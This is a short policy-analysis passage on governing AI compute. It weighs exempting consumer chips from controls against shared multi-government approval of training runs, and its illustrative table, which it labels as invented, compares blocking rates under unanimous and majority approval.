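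One way to limit abuse is to leave most computing alone. Only about one in 400,000 chips made in 2022 was an AI chip for data centres, and Sastry and colleagues want to exempt consumer machines from control. Governments can easily promise that exemption for a few years. But if algorithms keep improving, they will eventually have to either control consumer machines too or let people have the capabilities they meant to withhold.

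Another way is to share control of the chokepoint. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal under which certain training runs would need approval from all, or a majority, of a group of governments. The choice between the two rules matters a great deal. Suppose five governments each have a 10 per cent chance of refusing a harmless project for selfish reasons and an 80 per cent chance of refusing a dangerous one.

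| Rule | Harmless project blocked | Dangerous project blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All five must approve | 41% | over 99.9% |
| Three of the five must approve | about 1% | 94% |

Majority approval almost eliminates selfish refusals, but it lets through about one dangerous project in 17. These figures are invented and based on the assumption that the governments decide independently. Allies with the same commercial interests would often refuse the same harmless projects, so majority approval would protect outsiders less well than it does in the table.
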